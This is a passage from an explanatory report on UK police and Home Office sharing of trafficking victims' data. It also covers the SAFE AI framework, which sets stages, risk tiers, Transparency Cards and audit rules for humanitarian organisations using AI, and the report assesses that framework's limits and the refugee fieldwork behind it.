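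There is also little evidence that a firewall works. The review found one model abroad, a Dutch policy called "free in, free out", which lets people without legal status report a crime and leave the police station without being arrested. Nobody had systematically measured whether it increased reporting. That weakens the case for copying it, but the Home Office had no better evidence that its own protocol would reassure victims.

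### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Police reported 2,546 victims of crime to immigration enforcement between 2020 and 2022, including 601 victims of trafficking, according to The Justice Gap's *Victims of crime being reported to immigration enforcement by police*, which cites leaked documents obtained by The Guardian. In April 2024 the House of Lords voted by 214 to 208 for a firewall that would have covered modern slavery, according to the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *Peers defy government in landmark vote to secure safety for migrant victims* (2024). The amendment then went back to the Commons, and campaigners were still asking for a firewall the following year.

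In December 2025 the UK Government promised to make police seek a victim's consent before sharing her information with Immigration Enforcement. The promise, part of a plan on violence against women and girls, refers to people who experience domestic abuse and has no start date. Southall Black Sisters welcomed it as a limited measure. The Latin American Women's Rights Service (LAWRS, 2025), which had helped to negotiate it, said it was not a full firewall and asked for protection to cover victims of trafficking and exploitation too.

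Consent may also protect victims less than it seems to. Dolores Modern, writing for the same organisation in 2026, pointed to the NRM, which already requires consent. Many trafficking survivors arrive at support services without knowing that they agreed to share their data with the Home Office. A frightened person may not feel able to refuse when a police officer asks, perhaps in a language she barely speaks.

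Northern Ireland has gone further. Under an instruction of 30 January 2026, police there may give a victim's or witness's details to Immigration Enforcement only if checks suggest serious offending overseas and sharing is necessary to reduce the risk, according to the Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Witnesses, victims and suspects of crime and checking of immigration status*. A senior officer must authorise each referral. The Detail's *PSNI curbs migrant victims’ data sharing with Home Office* reports that officers must use email so that there is a record, and that police phones will be unable to call the referral line. Parallel Parliament's *Crime* (2026) records a Home Office minister telling Parliament in March that the decision to refer a victim lies with the Northern Ireland police. This suggests a police force can restrict sharing considerably without a new law.

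Neither the consent rule nor the Northern Irish instruction clearly changes what happens inside the NRM. The woman in the example would be safer going to the police, but a referral would still send her record to the Home Office. A firewall that protected her there would have to restrict data sharing between parts of the department.

### Transparency, accountability and fairness

The paper uses three concepts to explain why such problems are hard to fix. Transparency means that people can obtain information which an organisation has deliberately disclosed. Accountability means that an organisation has to justify its actions to somebody, answer questions and face consequences. Accountability depends on transparency, because nobody can question a decision they don't know about. But disclosure alone is not enough, because a victim who learns that the police passed on her details still needs someone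 with the power to act on it.

Participants from three sectors described powerful organisations, most often the Home Office, as a "black hole" that took in data and gave nothing back. The paper connects this with the "accountability horizon", the point in a chain of data exchanges beyond which an organisation cannot see. The term comes from earlier work by two of the paper's authors, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, with Michael Veale. A charity may know that it sent a record to the NRM but not who received it from there. The victim may see no further than the charity, so she can't easily withdraw her consent from recipients she has never heard of.

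Tracing a record quickly gets harder as the network grows. There are $n(n-1)$ possible one-way transfers among $n$ organisations, or 90 for ten organisations and 9,900 for a hundred. Most of these links will not exist, but anyone tracing a record has to find out which do.

More disclosure, the obvious remedy, can leave people understanding less. An organisation can publish raw logs that few people can read, or hide an embarrassing fact in thousands of pages. Even an honest list of every transfer might overwhelm a victim and her adviser. Disclosure can also put victims at risk of prosecution if it reveals details of crimes their exploiters forced them to commit. Hancock and colleagues favour "operational transparency", which covers what kinds of data an organisation holds, where the data has gone, whether anyone has copied it and how it is used. They would allow exceptions, such as for live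 criminal investigations.

The paper divides fairness into three parts: who has power and resources, how people are treated in formal procedures, and what happens to them as a result. These can conflict. If a charity passes on the woman's record without asking her and she gets a safe flat sooner, the outcome is good but the procedure was unfair to her. The paper concludes that no single standard of fairness will suit every exchange. That is reasonable, but it gives charities no method for deciding what to do when the parts conflict.

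### Where else to expect the same problems

Hancock and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever three conditions hold: misuse of the data could harm individuals or groups, for example through discrimination or renewed abuse; the data passes through complicated chains across sectors and borders; and laws or policies limit people's access to their data protection rights. They mention humanitarian aid, public health and public safety as likely settings. The conditions come from a single case study and would fit many programmes, so they are more useful as a warning than as a prediction of how often harm will occur.

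The paper's main example concerns the Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, many of whom fled to Bangladesh. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had shared refugees' personal data with the Bangladeshi government, which passed it to the government of Myanmar. The first two conditions clearly apply, because the data could endanger the refugees if the wrong people obtained it, and it crossed a border after only two transfers. The paper says less about the refugees' legal rights over the data than about the power of governments to demand it. It also relies on Human Rights Watch's account and does not cover what happened to the refugees afterwards. But the example is more concrete than most of the harms in the UK study, because it identifies who sent the data and who received it.

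## Rules for AI in humanitarian aid, 2025 to 2026

Hancock and colleagues expected the problems with UK slavery data to recur in humanitarian aid, where agencies hold sensitive information about people who can hardly refuse to provide it. Mazumder's next project, the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI (SAFE AI), is a free set of rules, checklists and forms for humanitarian organisations that use AI.

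CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, looks after the framework. It developed SAFE AI with the Turing and with Humanitarian AI Advisory, whose founder, Michael Tjalve, was previously chief AI architect at Microsoft Philanthropies. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry, paid for the project. The FCDO also hosted a soft launch in March 2025, which about 90 people attended in person or online, according to ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable*. CDAC Network warned at the start of the project that an underfunded sector might rush into unsafe uses of AI to cut costs.

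Mazumder is the second of the framework's five authors and one of four "founding architects" listed on the project's web page, CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*. The authors do not say who wrote which part, but they disclose that they used AI tools to help with research, structure and drafting. This follows their advice that aid organisations be open about AI.

Another founding architect, Sarah Spencer, is now deputy head of the FCDO's international technology department, according to her biography in *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). The document opens with a foreword in which two FCDO directors urge other donors to support the framework, and ends with a request for donors to fund the next phase. There is no sign that Spencer's job affected the grant, but the ministry's praise is not independent.

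Version 1.1 came out in May 2026, and CDAC Network replaced it with version 1.2 in August. The network's summary of version 1.2 includes the same four stages, three risk tiers and central record, but doesn't list the changes. The deadlines and contract terms below are from version 1.1 and may have changed.

### The governance gap

McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve made the case for the framework in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, published in March 2026. They argue that AI already affects who receives aid and whom agencies flag or exclude, yet the sector has no shared system for approving or checking it. General frameworks such as the EU's AI Act were not designed for war zones, where people may not know that a system has influenced a decision about them and have few ways to appeal.

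According to the paper, an agency cannot solve this with its own policy, because even the most capable agency cannot independently verify its own claims or fully answer for a product whose workings the vendor keeps hidden. The proposed remedy is independent assurance, in which an outside body checks a system against a common standard, much as inspectors certify aircraft.

Surveys support part of this argument. Tech Policy Press' *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sectors' AI Governance Crisis* cites a survey of 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries, 93% of whom had used AI tools. Another survey, from January 2026, found formal AI policies at 13% of local organisations and 39% of UN agencies, according to Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026*. These figures suggest that staff are using AI before their employers have set rules for it. They do not measure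 how often AI helps decide who gets food, since drafting a report with a chatbot also counts as using AI.

McElhinney and colleagues also argue for investment on the grounds that a shared standard shifts the question after a failure from "Why did you do this?" to "Did you follow the standard?" This argument is less reassuring, because the shift would help an agency that had followed the procedure, but a family that had wrongly lost its rations would still want to know why.

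### Stages, tiers and records

The framework divides an AI project into four stages: defining the problem, design, development, and deployment with monitoring. Each stage has a decision gate, where the organisation formally decides whether to continue, redesign, pause or stop. The team that builds the system should not also approve it, though the approving body can belong to the same organisation.

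Three risk tiers determine how much work this takes. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Tier | Effect on people | Example | Typical time | Part played by affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Internal advice, easy to reverse | A tool that summarises staff notes | 1 to 2 days | No full co-design |
| 2, enhanced | Shapes priorities, but staff decide | A tool that ranks households for visits | 1 to 2 weeks | Targeted engagement, with evidence of influence |
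| 3, high-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | A public chatbot about aid | Varies | Full co-design, with authority to require a pause |

An organisation that is unsure must choose the higher tier. The note summariser would probably move to a higher tier if staff fed it case notes with personal details. The household tool belongs in Tier 2 only while staff themselves choose whom to visit. If they work down the list until they run out of time, the ranking determines who gets help.

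The detailed forms are in *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*, a companion document by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026). Its Tier 1 advice is inconsistent, because one entry makes human oversight optional while another requires a person to review every output before anyone acts on it.

The Impact Assessment is a list of questions that a team works through in a workshop, first before it commits to AI and then, for Tiers 2 and 3, before it builds anything. The answers go into the Transparency Card, a running record with six sections:

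1. the system's purpose, suppliers and limits
2. the humanitarian context, risks and safeguards
3. the data and the model
4. deployment, monitoring and eventual closure
5. community involvement, responsibility and redress
6. references, versions and approvals.

A short version for Tier 1 should take less than an hour to fill in.

Technical assurance means testing the system before launch and at intervals afterwards. The tests cover seven qualities that the framework takes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: reliability, safety, security, explainability, privacy, fairness and accountability. McElhinney and colleagues cite an industry estimate from May 2025 that one thorough round of outside testing takes six weeks and costs £100,000 to £150,000. Six weeks of testing is hard to fit into the one or two weeks typical for Tier 2, where technical assurance is compulsory.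 A cheaper option combines the supplier's own test results with some in-house testing and a review by another agency or a university.

Right-to-audit clauses are meant to ensure that the organisation can get the evidence. They allow the organisation, or a qualified third party, to inspect a supplier's system, including its logs and the origin of its training data, during the contract and for a period afterwards. For Tiers 2 and 3, the contract should also set how often audits happen and allow the organisation to share the findings with a sector body. The organisation has to secure these terms before it signs, while it still has bargaining power.

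The framework treats a supplier's refusal as a red line. The fuller Transparency Card is less strict, since an organisation without audit rights records the reason and refers the matter to its oversight body "before proceeding". A small charity may need that flexibility when dealing with a large technology company, but the flexibility also makes the red line easier to cross.

### A chatbot at the four gates

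Suppose an agency in a refugee camp wants a chatbot to answer messages about food distributions and who is entitled to them.

At the first gate, the agency has to describe the problem without mentioning AI, for example that people walk for an hour to the office to ask when the next distribution is. Staff should discuss the problem with residents before anyone proposes a chatbot, and consider whether radio announcements or a phone line would do. They also check four red lines: whether the system could endanger people, spread harmful misinformation, exclude a group in a way nobody can detect and correct, or leave the agency too dependent on a supplier. If any of these could happen and the agency can't prevent it, the project ends. It should also end if the main reason for it is that a donor expects AI, and a documented refusal counts as a success.

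In this example, residents want the chatbot because the phone line is always busy. At the design stage, they and the agency agree on limits, such as a rule that the chatbot never asks for a name. Under the guidance, a chatbot should generate answers only on low-risk topics such as office hours. On more sensitive topics, it should give fixed text that an expert has checked. For mental health advice, the agency should offer an alternative without AI. The chatbot therefore gives the rules on who gets food as fixed text, and it does much less than the agency first intended. To pass the second gate, the agency also needs advice from outside experts and documented evidence that residents shaped the design.

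The agency then negotiates a contract that requires notice of changes to the model and lets it postpone updates. Before the third gate, it tests the chatbot on 1,000 questions. Of the 900 in the camp's main language, the chatbot answers 98% correctly, but it manages only 78% of the 100 in a smaller language. The overall score is

$$\frac{900 \times 0.98 + 100 \times 0.78}{1{,}000} = 0.96.$$

Speakers of the smaller language get a wrong answer more than a fifth of the time, even though a score of 96% looks good. The framework is well designed to catch this, because it requires the agency to test in the languages people speak and compare results between groups. Residents must take part, and any serious problem they find counts as evidence at the gate. But the framework sets no minimum score, so the agency itself decides whether 78% is good enough.

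If it launches the chatbot in the main language only and keeps a staffed phone line for everyone else, it must first name a person with the authority to switch the chatbot off, publish a summary of the Transparency Card, and tell residents how to challenge an answer.

The fourth gate applies for as long as the chatbot runs. The agency holds a formal review at least every three months and, because the system generates text, reviews a sample of its answers every month. If the distribution moves from Tuesday to Thursday but the chatbot still says Tuesday, families may queue for nothing. Whoever notices the error must log the incident, and the responsible manager must be told within 24 hours. The agency corrects or withdraws the answer before it investigates, and tells residents what went wrong. The manager can then let the chatbot continue, change how staff use it, send the problem to the supplier,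 pause the system or close it. McElhinney and colleagues warn that a long record with no incidents may mean that nobody is reporting them.

### The right to know and the power to stop

The framework rests on a claimed right to know when automation influences decisions about you, understand how it does so, and contest the result. The right extends to people who never use the system. A household at the bottom of the visit list might notice only that nobody comes. To contest its place, the family would have to learn that a ranking exists, get an explanation in a language they speak, and reach somebody who can send a visitor.

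The right to know also has a collective part: where several agencies use AI in the same camp, residents should be able to find out whether all the agencies meet the same standard. McElhinney and colleagues describe the right to know as an emerging global norm, but SAFE AI creates no binding obligations, so a refugee could not use SAFE AI to force an agency to explain anything.

The framework uses "community in the loop" to mean giving affected people a documented influence on a system's design, use and oversight. For the note summariser, staff need only consider whether it could affect refugees indirectly, for example if its summaries are later used in decisions about aid. For the household tool, the agency needs evidence that residents shaped it, perhaps by pointing out that it misses people without registration papers. The chatbot requires full co-design, in which residents share in decisions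 from the start, and the agency should pay them for their time. Residents must also have the authority to have the chatbot paused or stopped. An agency that can't meet these conditions should not launch the system.

This is the boldest requirement in the framework, but the drafting weakens it. At the fourth gate, a senior manager has authority over every outcome, including a pause or closure. The conditions for community authority also let an agency keep some decisions to itself, provided it says so and gives its reasons. If residents wanted the chatbot switched off and the manager didn't, both could cite the framework.

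### The fieldwork in Kakuma and Kalobeyei

The project began its research with refugees in December 2024, when 193 people joined focus groups in Kakuma refugee camp and Kalobeyei settlement in Kenya. The local partner was FilmAid Kenya, which had worked in the camp for years. Trained local facilitators also took part. Suge and colleagues (2026) published the findings in *From experimentation to engagement*, an academic paper that Mazumder did not co-write.

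According to McElhinney and colleagues, the fieldwork indicated that token participation comes from unequal power between aid givers and recipients, and between technical experts and people with direct experience of a crisis, rather than from refugees knowing too little about AI. Teaching refugees about AI will not fix that by itself. Organisations had sometimes consulted residents and then ignored them, which gave residents little reason to expect better from a consultation on AI. One participant said refugees needed to be involved in decisions because "we refugees are the ones affected".

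The framework calls such token exercises "participation washing" and treats them as the main way participation fails. The fieldwork is useful evidence of what refugees have come to expect from agencies. It is weaker evidence of whether co-design works, because it was a pilot with no deployed AI system. People who depend on aid may also have held back some criticism in a project run by aid organisations.

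The authors believe this was the first time that testimony from people in a crisis had fed directly into an AI framework for the whole humanitarian sector. Their account of the next 17 months describes meetings with experts, donors and aid organisations, but no point at which the residents could approve or reject the text. McElhinney and colleagues' own tools define consultation without real decision-making authority as participation washing. That label seems harsh for openly described research, but it shows how rarely anyone, including the authors, meets the standard.

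*Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* criticises the sector more broadly, warning that participation can become a condition of getting help while others control the data and decisions. In the chatbot example, a resident who refused to use it might wait longer at the office. The article regards such risks as structural, which implies that better procedures will not remove them.

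McElhinney and colleagues concede much of this, writing that real co-design is very rare in the sector and that an organisation may have to answer for AI systems it can't inspect. They propose audit rights, exit terms and a willingness to refuse AI. These would help an agency that already wants to share power or stand up to a vendor, but they can't force a reluctant agency to do either.

### Who checks the agencies

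In SAFE AI's present form, called Phase 1, organisations monitor themselves, approve their own systems and decide whether to keep using them. Its authors nevertheless insist that SAFE AI is not self-assessment.

McElhinney and colleagues reply that in a self-assessment an organisation defines good practice for itself, whereas SAFE AI's criteria come from outside the organisation and produce evidence that others can inspect and compare. This is an advantage because a donor could compare two agencies' Transparency Cards and see that one had tested its chatbot in every local language and the other had not.

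But the reply covers only who writes the questions. The agency still assesses its own answers and, as with the chatbot's 78%, decides what score is good enough. The tools leave minimum tests and thresholds to Phase 2, so two agencies could both report success with very different error rates. For now, SAFE AI is self-assessment against an external list of questions, and the project itself describes Phase 1 as the foundation for assurance, "not assurance itself".

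Phase 2 would set up an independent audit body and a shared collection of Transparency Cards. Organisations in the Global South would pay nothing. In May 2026 the authors were still consulting donors about this phase, and CDAC Network still described independent assurance as the next step when it released version 1.2.

The delay matters most to small organisations, because the tiers depend on risk, not size. A local charity with a public chatbot has the same duties as a UN agency. That is fair to refugees, who suffer the same harm from a wrong answer whoever sends it. But few local charities could pay £100,000 for an outside assessment, and the authors want donors to make SAFE AI a condition of funding. Unless the shared service is available first, this could leave high-risk AI to the large agencies, or encourage small ones to fill in the forms without doing the work.

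There is little evidence of adoption, and CDAC Network's page does not name any organisation that has adopted the framework. According to CDAC Network's *Community of Practice*, members of its discussion group test the tools and give feedback. Save the Children, the Norwegian Refugee Council and the British Red Cross attended a design workshop at the Turing in October 2025, but their attendance does not show that they have submitted a system to the four gates. A library of case studies has been deferred to Phase 2, so an agency considering SAFE AI has no collection of examples showing whether the framework has changed or stopped a real system.
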